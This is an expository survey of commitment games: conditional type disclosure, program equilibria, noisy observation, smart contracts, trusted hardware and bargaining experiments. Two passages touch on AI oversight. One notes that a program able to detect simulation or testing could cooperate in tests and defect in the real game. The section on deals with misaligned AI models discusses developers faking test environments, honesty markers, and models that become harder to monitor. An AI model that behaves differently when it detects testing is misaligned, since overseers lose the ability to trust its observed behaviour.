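In the treasure game the players want the same thing, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. Forges covers the general case. If players make conditional commitments after learning their types, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet three conditions:

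- **Feasible:** some plan yields them. A plan assigns a correlated strategy to each combination of types.
- **Incentive compatible:** no type would gain by passing for another.
- **Interim individually rational:** for each player, the others have a punishment that holds every type of that player to no more than the plan gives that type. ("Interim" means that players know their own types but not the others'.) The punishers don't know which type they face, so a single punishment has to work against all of them.

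Incentive compatibility is necessary because a player can always submit the device that another type would have submitted, and the opponent's device would respond as it does to that other type. If the player gained by doing this, the original choices would not be an equilibrium.

Devices can support such a plan if we add a reported type to each device in the universal device space. If both players name the same plan, their reports determine which lottery the devices carry out. Otherwise, both devices play their fall-back actions. A player who lies about their type gains nothing because the plan is incentive compatible, and a player who names another plan faces the punishment.

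### What incentive compatibility costs

Suppose a seller owns an item that is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 20 or 100 to a buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each person knows only their own value. Both would gain from trading at a suitable price unless the item is worth 80 to the seller and 20 to the buyer. If they always traded in the other three cases, their combined gain would average (20 + 100 + 20)/4 = 35.

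When the values are 0 and 20, the price can be at most 20, or the buyer would lose money. When they are 80 and 100, it must be at least 80. We set these two prices at 20 and 80, which makes lying as unattractive as possible, and write *p* for the price when the values are 0 and 100.

- A seller with a value of 0 expects (20 + *p*)/2 from honesty. Claiming a value of 80 means selling only to the buyer who values the item at 100, for an expected 80/2 = 40. Honesty therefore requires *p* to be at least 60.
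- A buyer with a value of 100 expects (100 − *p*)/2 + (100 − 80)/2 from honesty. Claiming a value of 20 means buying only from the seller with a value of 0, for an expected (100 − 20)/2 = 40. Honesty therefore requires *p* to be at most 40.

No price satisfies both, and payments when no trade occurs would not help. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the same problem arises in a broad class of sales.

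The pair can still do fairly well by making lies less profitable. They can set *p* at 50 and use a lottery to cancel one in six of the sales at prices of 20 and 80. The low-value seller and the high-value buyer then each expect to gain 33⅓ whether they lie or tell the truth. The average joint gain is also 33⅓, the most that any incentive-compatible plan can achieve here without making someone trade at a loss. The pair loses 1⅔ on average because they sometimes have to give up a sale that both want.

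They could avoid this loss by committing before they learn their values. For example, they could agree that the buyer will pay 60 after reporting a value of 100 and 10 after reporting 20. The buyer would receive the item unless the seller reports 80 and the buyer reports 20. Neither can gain by lying, and all worthwhile sales go ahead. On average the seller gains 15 and the buyer 20, so both would sign. But a seller who already knows that the item is worth 80 would refuse, because receiving 35 on average and giving up the item half the time means an average loss of 5.

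The chance to back out after learning more also limits what repeated play can achieve. When everyone knows the payoffs, commitments and endless repetition support the same outcomes. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, give an example in which private information makes these outcomes differ. Two people prefer different activities. A normal person gets 3 if they do their own favourite together, 1 if they do the other's favourite together, and 0 if they are apart. A greedy person gets 3 from their own favourite, with or without company. Under the plan, two normal people toss a coin to choose the activity, a normal person joins a greedy one in the greedy person's favourite, and two greedy people do their own favourites separately.

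If the other person is normal with probability *q*, honesty is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* to a normal person, and pretending to be greedy is worth 3*q*. With commitments, the plan therefore works if *q* is at most ½. In the endlessly repeated game it works only if *q* is at most ⅕, because a normal person who has pretended to be greedy, and then discovers that the other is greedy too, can abandon the plan and still secure ¾ per round. In another of their examples, in which two players may contribute to a public good, the endlessly repeated game sometimes has no equilibrium at all. In *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, Forges (2016) studies contracts that players may likewise still reject after exchanging information.

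### Disclosing facts on condition

If the buyer and the seller could prove their values, they could trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's value was higher. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) generalize this idea in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, where each player's device conditions both its action and the disclosure of its owner's type on the other players' devices. They prove that the equilibrium payoffs are then all the feasible and interim individually rational payoffs, even those that are not incentive compatible.

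Letting players disclose their types unconditionally is often enough, because of an effect that economists call unraveling. The players with the best news disclose it, so silence suggests worse news, which gives the next-best types a reason to disclose, and so on. But disclosure can expose a player to exploitation, as in an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from Slantchev and Tarar's work on the causes of war.

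Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1, and they go to war over it if country 2 refuses. Suppose war lowers each country's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 2 then expects 0.5 from war if strong and 0.2 if weak. If country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that country 2 is strong, its best offer is 0.2, which gives country 1 an expected payoff of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675. An offer of 0.5, which both types would accept, would give it only 0.5. A strong country 2 therefore fights, which lowers the countries' combined payoff by 0.2.

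Country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences. Suppose that a sneak attack on this point would benefit country 1 and reduce country 2's payoff by 0.2. After an inspection, a strong country 2 would receive an offer of 0.5 and then suffer the attack, which would leave it with 0.3, so it would rather fight.

Country 2 can use a conditional device that admits the inspectors only if country 1's device is bound to offer 0.6 to a strong opponent and not to exploit the weak point. Each country then gets 0.1 more than it would from a war. The plan isn't incentive compatible, because a weak country 2 would like the same offer, but a weak country 2 can't pass the inspection and gets 0.2 as before.

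The condition matters because the inspectors learn two things at once. If they could assess only the army, a strong country 2 would admit them unconditionally, and a refusal would reveal weakness. Even then, according to *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), people who can disclose evidence are worse off in some equilibria than if they couldn't.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, uses an auction to show how large the gain can be. Two firms bid for a prize. The higher bidder wins, but both pay their bids. Each firm's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation and each bids half the square of it. A firm with a valuation of 0.8 bids 0.32 and wins 80% of the time, so its expected profit is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.32. If both firms could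 prove their valuations, they could agree that the one with the higher valuation would bid next to nothing and the other would bid zero. The same firm's expected profit would then be almost 0.64.

### How the devices avoid circularity

"I'll disclose my type if you disclose yours" is as circular as "I'll do what you do". DiGiovanni and Clifton remove the circularity in the same way as Kalai and colleagues, by making each device respond to the identity of the other devices. The players choose a target plan and a designated device for each player, which follows two rules:

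1. Disclose the owner's type to every player who has the designated device, and to nobody else.
2. If all the other players have the designated devices, play the owner's part in the target plan for the types disclosed. Otherwise, punish the player who deviated.

When someone deviates, the players who keep to the plan still disclose their types to each other, because the harshest punishment may depend on those types. They do not disclose their types to the deviator, who could use them to avoid the punishment. Because the plan responds to proven types, players cannot misreport their types, so incentive compatibility is no longer needed.

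The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Each player must be able to prove their exact type or disclose nothing. Players must also be able to recognize one another's devices and bind themselves to what the devices do. If a plan involves lotteries, they also need a random signal that they all trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither human institutions nor AI systems have the transparency and power to commit that the theorem requires, and they present the result as an ideal standard.

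### A program that discloses conditionally

Because the designated devices recognize only each other, they are as fragile as programs that cooperate only with exact copies. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also extend Oesterheld's simulating program, which with a small probability ε cooperates without checking the other program. In their version, εGroundedFairSIRBot, cooperating means disclosing one's type and playing one's part in the target plan. The program decides separately whether to disclose and how to act, and it makes these decisions by simulating the other players' decisions about both.

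A program at the end of a chain of simulations can play its part only if it knows the other players' types, so the others have to disclose them at the same point. The number of simulations also grows exponentially, because each one can start several more. If each simulation stopped at random, independently of the others, some branches might never end.

A shared random sequence solves both problems. It contains one number between 0 and 1 for each level of simulation. If the number for a level is below ε, all copies of the program at that level disclose without further checks. Once this happens at two levels in a row, the chain ends, and all the copies above cooperate. The programs have no access to their level, since a program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

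With ε = 0.05, it takes 420 levels on average to get two such numbers in a row, compared with 20 levels for Oesterheld's program. The result is also only an approximate equilibrium, because a deviator may meet a program that cooperates without checking. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that nobody can gain more than

δ = ū[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1]

by deviating, where ū is the highest payoff in the game. That is about 11% of ū for ε = 0.05 and 2% for ε = 0.01, but the smaller value requires about 10,000 levels on average.

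If a program's source code contains its owner's private information, anyone who can read the code learns that information without any disclosure. The owner could keep the information in a separate module and show only the module that makes decisions. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices decide. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything that another agent's device had refused to disclose.

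### Contracts that give their authors away

Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, let players write any contract that a formal language can express, rather than designing a space of commitment devices to suit the theorem. They arrive at a smaller set of outcomes than Forges does because a contract can reveal a player's type even if the player never discloses it.

One of Peters and Szentes's motivating examples is a Pennsylvania tax rule that exempts workers who live in states with a "reciprocal" agreement. A reciprocal law has to refer to another law that refers back to it. In the model, every text has a code number, and a contract specifies which actions its author may take for each combination of the other contracts' code numbers. They prove that contracts in such a language can refer to each other without circularity. After seeing all the contracts, the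 players choose among the actions their own contracts allow.

When there is no private information, this leads to a folk theorem. With private information, it can fail to support outcomes that a central mediator could bring about. Peters and Szentes (2009), in the working-paper version, give an example in which Row has one of two equally likely types and Column has no private information:

| | Column: A | Column: B |
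|---|---|---|
| **Row of type 1: A** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Row of type 1: B** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 |
| **Row of type 2: A** | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **Row of type 2: B** | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Both players want to play A if Row is type 1 and B if Row is type 2, which gives each a payoff of 3. This plan is incentive compatible, since Row would get only 2 by lying. But Column's action must depend on Row's type, so Row must write a different contract for each type. Column can then write a contract that leaves both actions open, read Row's contract, and choose an action.

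Suppose Column learns in this way that Row is of type 1, and Row responds by playing A with probability π. Column gets 4 − π from A and 5π − 1 from B. The larger of these is at least 19/6, about 3.17, and the same holds for type 2. Column therefore gains by deviating, so no contracts support the plan.

If Column didn't know Row's type, Row could punish much more effectively by playing B as type 1 and A as type 2. Column would then expect a payoff of 1.5 from either action. The devices with reported types described above make this punishment possible, because Column's device can respond to Row's report only if both players have named the same plan. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's equilibrium, a player submits the same device whatever their type, so the device reveals nothing about it.

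This difference disappears if the players' types are independent and affect only their own payoffs, as in the sale above. Knowing a punisher's type then helps a deviator only by making the punisher's actions more predictable. The punisher can prevent this by ignoring their type and choosing each action with the same overall probability as before. Peters and Szentes's contracts can then support everything a mediator could.

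Revealing types can even make an agreement easier to sustain. In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Celik and Peters (2014) assume that players can't commit to punishments, so if they fail to agree, they play the base game with whatever they have learned. In one of their examples, two firms with private costs consider a cartel. If each firm is equally likely to have high or low costs, a low-cost firm 1 expects a profit of 196 without an agreement. If firm 2's contract reveals its costs, firm 1 instead expects 256 when those costs are high and about 128 when they are low, for an average of 192. The average is lower because a low-cost firm 2 produces more when firm 1 knows that firm 2's costs are low. Firm 1 therefore has less to gain by refusing the cartel.

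### Whether preferences can be verified

DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem assumes that players can prove their types, whether these describe their strength or their preferences. This is its weakest premise when it comes to preferences. Inspectors can assess an army, and a seller can show invoices or a rival offer, but it is much harder to prove how much you want something. A bank statement shows that a buyer could pay 100 for an item, but not that the item is worth 100 to them. In the war example, country 2 might be able to prove its strength but not how much suffering it would accept to keep the territory.

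Software can avoid this problem if its goals are readable in its code, but a neural network's goals may not be. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents will be able to understand even each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate, and the agents' preferences may be no easier to understand.

Someone who reads a program can verify what it will pursue, but not what its owner wants. Suppose the buyer and the seller in the earlier example each send a program, and the programs disclose the values they contain and trade at the midpoint. A buyer who values the item at 100 expects a gain of (50 + 10)/2 = 30 from a program that contains this value. A program with a value of 20 would buy only from a seller with a value of 0, at a price of 10, and the buyer would expect a gain of 90/2 = 45. The buyer therefore does better by giving the program a false value, which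 the program then accurately discloses. Incentive compatibility again imposes a constraint, here on what people tell their programs.

Partial verification can still help. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in their 2022 version that incentive compatibility is needed only for the information that remains private. In the sale, the seller need only prove their value, perhaps with records of what the item cost to make. The price can then be 20 when the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 20, 40 when they are 0 and 100, and 80 when they are 80 and 100. A buyer with a value of 100 expects (60 + 20)/2 = 40 from honesty and 80/2 = 40 from claiming a value of 20, so lying brings no gain. All worthwhile sales go ahead without anyone verifying the buyer's value.

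## Observing and enforcing a commitment

The commitment folk theorem assumes that each device recognizes the other without error and that both devices do exactly what their owners committed them to do, but real commitments can fail in both ways. For example, a flexible lawyer could mistake a tough lawyer for a flexible one, or take a bribe to ignore the client's instructions.

### How much error the cap game tolerates

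Suppose a flexible lawyer mistakes a defector for another flexible lawyer with probability *q* and makes no other mistakes. For a defector, this is like facing Oesterheld's program, which cooperates with probability ε without checking. The defector's expected payoff is 1 + 2*q*, and hiring a flexible lawyer instead would give 2, so conditional cooperation is an equilibrium as long as *q* is at most ½. This limit is lower when defecting against a cooperator has a higher payoff. If that payoff were 6 instead of 3, the defector would expect 1 + 5*q*, and conditional cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium for *q* above ⅕.

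Lawyers may also mistake a flexible colleague for a defector. If each does so independently with probability *r*, two clients with flexible lawyers get 2 − *r* each on average, and cooperation requires 2*q* + *r* ≤ 1. The probability of trusting a defector therefore counts twice as much as the probability of suspecting a flexible lawyer. If the two probabilities are equal, cooperation is possible as long as each is at most 1/3.

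These limits are for a fixed *q*, but a defector has an incentive to raise *q* by hiring a tough lawyer who poses as a flexible one, so the relevant *q* is the success rate of the best available disguise.

### Slight noise and the advantage of moving first

A famous result suggests that commitments are far more fragile than this. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a leader who commits to an action and a follower who sees that action imperfectly. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example:

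| | Follower: A | Follower: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: A** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: B** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower wants to match the leader, while the leader gets 1 more from B than from A whatever the follower does. If they choose at the same time, both play B and get 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader can commit to A, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

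Now suppose the follower's information is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader has chosen A, a report of B must be a mistake, so the follower plays A regardless. But then the leader can switch to B without changing what the follower does, and get 6. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is for both to play B, however small the chance of error. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

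Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ignoring mixed strategies. When the error rate ε is small, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader plays A with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 1%, a report of B is equally likely to come from a leader who chose A and a mistaken report (0.99 × 0.01) or from a leader who chose B and a correct one (0.01 × 0.99). The follower is then indifferent, and responds to the report by playing A with probability

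(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε),

or about 0.49. This makes the leader indifferent too, with an expected payoff of 4.99 from either action. The leader's occasional choice of B gives the follower a reason to take the reports seriously. Turocy calculates that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the reports are at least 75% accurate. (At 99% accuracy there is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely plays A.)

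Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions with economics students in Berlin. Their game had the same structure, with 20 pairs at each error rate, and nobody met the same opponent twice. The number of leaders out of 20 who chose A was:

| Error rate | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

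The groups were small, but with noise, commitment became more common as players gained experience. This contradicts Bagwell's prediction that commitment would disappear, and broadly fits the mixed equilibrium. Huck and Müller think the players without noise got bored, since many switched to B for no apparent reason.

A cost of observing the leader can have a similar effect to noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the leader's move were unobservable, because a follower who is already confident of that move won't pay to observe it. But *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that in a contest where the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy, a mixed equilibrium preserves the full value of commitment. For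 games with several leaders and followers, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that small noise typically leaves at least one of the original outcomes approximately intact.

Conditional cooperation in the cap game survives much larger errors, even in pure strategies, because a device must act on what it observes. Bagwell's follower can dismiss a surprising report as a mistake, but a flexible lawyer who identifies the other lawyer as tough has to defect, even if the client is sure that the other side hired a flexible lawyer. A player who considers defecting therefore knows that the other side's lawyer will defect in response whenever the identification is correct.

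### Delegation that nobody sees

A commitment can't depend on another commitment that is completely hidden. Suppose Row and Column each instruct an agent in the cap game, and neither side can see the other's instructions. Column's agent will act the same way whatever Row writes, so Row gets 1 more by telling its agent to defect. The outcome is therefore the same as it would be without agents.

Hidden commitments can matter when players move in turn. Suppose Row offers Column a share of $10, and both get nothing if Column refuses. Without a prior commitment, Column would accept $1. But suppose Column has irrevocably told an agent to refuse anything below $5. If Row expects this, Row offers $5 even without seeing the instruction, and Column has no reason to change it. It is also an equilibrium for Row to expect no such instruction and offer $1, with Column's agent free to accept. A hidden commitment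 can thus sustain an expectation that Row already has, but Column cannot use it to change that expectation. *Unobserved Delegation*, a 1997 paper by Fershtman and Kalai that Kalai and colleagues cite, studies such hidden arrangements.

### Programs that know part of the other's code

Duclaux and colleagues study the range between full observation and none. In their model, a program receives a probability distribution over the opponent's possible programs instead of the opponent's source code. The distribution depends on which program the opponent submitted. Under full observation, it assigns probability 1 to that program, as in an ordinary program game. With no observation, the distribution is the same whichever program the opponent submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

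Between these extremes, the amount of information matters less than whether it reveals what a program will do. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for every program they might submit and any information it might receive about the opponent, they could substitute another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action they like. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game, because a player who isn't already playing a best response could switch to a lookalike program that plays one without changing the opponent's action. In the cap game, this leaves only mutual defection.

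Column may learn a great deal about Row's program by testing it before the game without learning anything that deters Row from defecting. Suppose Column can run the program against a hundred sample opponents. If the program can distinguish these tests from the real game, Row can submit one that cooperates in all hundred tests and defects in the real game.

Duclaux and colleagues tested the effect of transparency with the eight programs and the payoffs from their simulations. Those payoffs favour cooperation somewhat more than the cap game's, because mutual defection yields 0 instead of 1, and they would allow a *q* of up to ⅔.

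They varied transparency and caution. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. Caution is the minimum probability at which a program cooperates. With a caution level of 0.8, for example, a program cooperates if there is at least an 80% chance that the opponent is one it would cooperate with under full transparency. One set of signals made it hard to distinguish programs that behaved similarly, and another made it hard to distinguish programs whose code looked similar.

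Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With signals based on behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution level of 0.5, cooperation required a transparency of 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code. This threshold rose with each further increase in caution, and programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

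A cautious program is harder to fool, but it also rejects partners that it can't identify well enough. A version of DupocBot that relies on such signals loses its protection against exploitation, because its opponent may not be one of the programs that the signal suggests.

The exact thresholds depend on these eight programs, the payoffs and the signals, and on the assumption that proofs of failed searches are too long to find. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always allows more outcomes in equilibrium. More cooperation is also not always desirable, since people who use AI systems to check one another may want to prevent those systems from cooperating.

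### Smart contracts and cryptographic proofs

Reading a commitment is useful only if its owner can't replace or override it afterwards. A smart contract is one way to prevent this. It is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. If the caps in the cap game were digital, both players could deposit them with a smart contract, which would swap the caps if both had named mutual cooperation as their target and return them otherwise.

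Such a contract can enforce commitments only over what it holds. If the caps are physical objects, it can hold a deposit from each player instead, but somebody has to report whether the players handed over their caps. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, illustrate the problem of false inputs with two cars at an intersection. A signal tells one car to stop and the other to proceed with caution. The second car gets a payoff of 6 by obeying and 7 by driving fast. Each car could inspect the other's program to check that it obeys the signal, but an owner could leave the program alone and alter the car so that it misreads "caution" as "fast".

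The people who run the ledger can also interfere. According to Sun and colleagues, those who decide the order of transactions can see what others have submitted and insert their own transactions just before or after. This would ruin a jointly controlled lottery, because an operator who saw Row's number could help Column submit a winning one.

Cryptography offers a partial remedy, as in Blum's coin toss by telephone. Each player first publishes a fingerprint of their number, which is a short code that hides the number. No one can find a different number with the same fingerprint, so the players can't change their numbers later. They reveal them once both fingerprints are on the ledger. However, the player who reveals second already knows the result and may refuse to reveal if it is bad. The contract could count a refusal as a loss, but an operator could then make Row lose by keeping Row's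 message off the ledger. Sun and colleagues list this kind of disruption among the likely attacks.

There are two ways to make sure a program off the ledger runs as promised. One is a cryptographic proof that a computation followed a given program. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that such proofs worked for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. The other, which was more common in practice, is to monitor the parties and penalize anyone who breaks a commitment.

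Penalties have to be larger when some breaches go unnoticed. If monitoring catches only one breach in five, the fine for breaking a promise to cooperate in the cap game has to exceed 5 instead of 1. If the gain were occasionally 1,000, the fine would then have to exceed 5,000, and a deposit based on the usual case would be far too small. Sun and colleagues see this as the main weakness of monitoring, and mention an attack that exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

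### Committing to forget

Hardware can enforce commitments too. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. The hardware can also issue a signed statement identifying the program running inside. Together, these features address the theorem's two assumptions, that the other party can see which program is running and that the owner can't alter it.

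In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) use this technology to let a buyer commit to forgetting information it doesn't buy. Suppose a piece of information is equally likely to be worth $10 or nothing to a buyer, and the seller wants $6 for it. The buyer won't pay $6 for something worth $5 on average. If the seller let the buyer look first, the buyer would already have the information and no reason to pay. The buyer can instead send an AI agent into a protected environment, where the agent inspects the information and buys it only if it is valuable. Otherwise the environment deletes what the agent has learned. When the information is valuable, the buyer gains $4 and the seller gets $6.

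The hardware binds the agent to run a particular program and to delete its memory. Schlegel and Sun say that this slows programs by at most 7% on recent chips. Attackers have nevertheless extracted secrets from such environments by measuring how long operations take or which parts of memory a program uses. Both parties must also trust the manufacturer, which certifies the hardware with its signature. The guarantee covers only what happens inside the environment, so deleting the agent's memory doesn't help if the buyer gets the information in some other way.

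A signed statement that a certain neural network is running doesn't reveal how that network will behave. This doesn't matter for a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because it only needs to compare fingerprints. But DupocBot would have to prove something about the network's behaviour, and a fingerprint doesn't help with that.

### Legal terms for transactions between agents

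Contracts between people usually rely on courts, which can intervene only if they can find out what the parties agreed. This may be difficult when AI agents make millions of purchases a day without human review. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which helps settle disputes outside court, and several technology companies introduced the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording such agreements.

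Before buying, an agent retrieves the seller's terms and checks them against a fingerprint the seller has quoted. If it goes ahead, the fingerprint becomes part of the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy to prove which terms applied, so neither can alter the terms unnoticed.

However, the AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that the protocol only makes an agreement provable and "does not make an agreement enforceable." A seller can still take the money and deliver nothing, and the fingerprint doesn't show whether the goods arrived. The buyer then has to find the seller and go to an arbitrator or a court. A blockchain payment usually can't be reversed, as the AAA's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes* explains, but a court can order the seller to make a new payment to the buyer.

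For a purchase of a few dollars, a legal dispute would cost more than it could recover. *Level 4* of the Legal Context Protocol's draft specification therefore lists alternatives, such as holding the payment until certain conditions are met or having an intermediary compare what the seller promised with what the seller delivered. The parties must then trust the intermediary. The standard supports conditional commitment mainly by making terms observable, since an agent can read the other party's terms before deciding whether to accept them.

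### When one party controls what the other sees

All these methods assume that each party can independently check the other's commitment. An AI model may have no way to check a promise from its developer. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, considers deals in which a model with its own goals promises to be safe and useful for some years. In return, people promise to compensate it later if they can verify that it complied and that it would spend the resources acceptably. Under current law, the model cannot sue if they break this promise. People the model has reason to trust, or a foundation with trustees, could instead hold the money on its behalf.

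In the discussion of the proposal, Mikhail Samin objects that a model can't easily verify that the developer signed such a contract, because the developer could fake the whole environment in which the model reads about it. In the terms of Duclaux and colleagues, the developer has undetectable deviations. The model receives the same text whether the promise is real or not, so keeping the promise gets the developer no more cooperation than faking it.

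Developers also have a legitimate reason to fake such offers, because they test how models behave in invented situations. If 99 of every 100 offers a model receives are tests, and it can't tell the tests from real offers, it should treat each offer as having a 1% chance of being real.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes markers for statements that a company guarantees are honest, an idea that also appears in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. The company would train its models to recognize the markers, remove them from users' messages, log every use and publish quarterly reports on its compliance. If all genuine offers and only one in a thousand tests carried the markers, a marked offer in the example would have a 91% chance of being real.

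The policy binds the company only through its reputation and its employees' willingness to report violations. The company could break it, and the draft makes exceptions for some tests. The model also learns about the policy from training data that the company selected. Forethought answers that a long public record of the policy would be hard to fake convincingly. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests avoiding part of the problem by favouring deals that people can verifiably complete soon, so that less depends on long-term promises.

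Nardo thinks credibility depends on how freely the model can interact with the world. A developer can easily fake an email from a trusted person, but it would be harder to fake a video call, and harder still to fake the whole internet. But David Manheim points out in the same discussion that a model with that much freedom is also harder for people to monitor.

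## Bargaining when both sides can commit

Players who can perfectly observe and enforce each other's commitments still have to choose compatible ones. In fight-or-relinquish, the universal device space supports every division of the prize from (8, 2) to (2, 8). Suppose Row commits to accept only (8, 2) and Column commits to accept only (2, 8). Their targets don't match, so both devices fall back on fighting and each player gets 2.

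This clash is an equilibrium, because giving in completely is also worth 2. Milder demands can clash too. If Row insists on (7, 3) and Column on (3, 7), either of them would have got 3 by giving in, but they choose their devices simultaneously, so neither knows the other's demand when choosing.

Even a reasonable player can end up in such a clash. Suppose Row thinks that Column will name (8, 2) with probability *q* and (5, 5) otherwise. Row then expects 2 + 6*q* from naming (8, 2) and 5 − 3*q* from naming (5, 5), so naming (8, 2) is better if *q* is above ⅓. Column may be equally hopeful about (2, 8). Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium the players will reach, if any, the problem of equilibrium selection.

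### What talking can achieve

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination, and they suggest combining contracts with non-binding "cheap talk". The parents in the custody dispute, for example, could talk and then both sign the contract that decides the matter with numbers in sealed envelopes, which is worth 2.5 to each. Without a contract, in the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each parent insists with 60% probability and expects only 1.2.

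The even lottery stands out because the parents are in identical positions, but they could sign other contracts. One that gives the first parent custody 90% of the time is worth 2.9 to that parent and 2.1 to the other, which is still much better for both than 1.2. Talking may not settle which contract they sign, since each parent can claim to be ready to insist on the one they prefer, whether or not they mean it.

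*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes why reaching an agreement is difficult in general. Whether an agreement benefits both players depends on what would happen without it, which they may not know. If each expects the other to back down, no agreement will look good to both. Even players with similar expectations have a reason to misreport them to get better terms.

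Kalai and colleagues also mention offering players only devices that lead to efficient or "fair" outcomes, which would require whoever designs the device space to decide what is fair.

### Why bargainers demand too much

Schelling's house buyer and seller lose their sale if both make binding bets to hold out for incompatible prices. Later theorists asked why rational bargainers would take this risk. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, bargainers decide whether to attempt a commitment before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) studied commitment attempts that may fail, and let bargainers wait instead.

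Suppose Row and Column can divide $10 and get nothing if they disagree. Each may try to commit to a demand, and each attempt succeeds with 80% probability, independently of the other. If only one attempt succeeds, the other player takes what is left. If neither succeeds, they split the money equally.

If Column tries to claim the whole $10, Row can respond in two ways:

- **Wait.** Row gets $5 if Column's attempt fails and nothing otherwise, which is $1 on average.
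- **Try to claim the whole $10 too.** Row gets $10 if only Row's attempt holds (16% of the time) and $5 if both fail (4%), which is $1.80 on average.

Row therefore does better by making the incompatible demand, and so does Column. Both attempts to commit succeed 64% of the time, and when they do, the money is lost. Each player's expected payoff is $1.80, when each could have had $5.

Modest demands don't solve the problem. If Column tries to commit to $5, Row can wait and get $5 whether or not the attempt holds, so Row gains nothing by committing. But if Row waits, Column would rather demand everything. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) write in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that in the only equilibrium of Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, both players attempt to claim the entire sum. They add that the outcome is efficient in models where players can choose to back down and know exactly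 what they would lose by doing so. Commitments then affect only how the sum is divided.

Taking turns also prevents the clash. In the example, if Row goes first and the attempt to claim $10 holds, Column sees this and gains nothing from a rival demand. If Row's attempt fails, Column tries. Row expects $8.20 and Column $1.80, so they waste nothing, and they can toss a coin to decide who goes first. Hang and Wen prove a similar result for larger groups that must agree unanimously. Members who attempt their commitments simultaneously demand too much and delay agreement, but they agree immediately if they make their attempts in a random order and see which earlier ones have succeeded. The first to succeed gets the advantage, and the others demand no more than they could expect from further negotiation.

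### An experiment with binding demands

Chlaß and Miettinen tested how people use such commitments. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena bargained in pairs over €12 for 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. A proposer suggested a division, and a responder set the lowest share they would accept. If the proposal offered the responder less than that, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

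In the basic version, the proposer didn't see the responder's minimum. In a second version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. In a third, both players could simultaneously commit to minimum shares before the proposal.

If both players are selfish, the proposer would take all €12 in the first version, which has no commitments, because the responder gains nothing by refusing. In the second version, the responder would set a binding minimum of €10 and leave the proposer €2, which is what the proposer would get if they disagreed. The prediction for the third version is the same as for the second, because the proposer does at least as well by waiting to see the responder's demand.

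Responders used their power to commit, but they usually demanded only about half the money, and none committed to €10. In the basic version, by contrast, seven proposers tried to keep €10 or more, 39 times in total. When both sides could commit, nearly all commitments in the later rounds were for €5 or €6.

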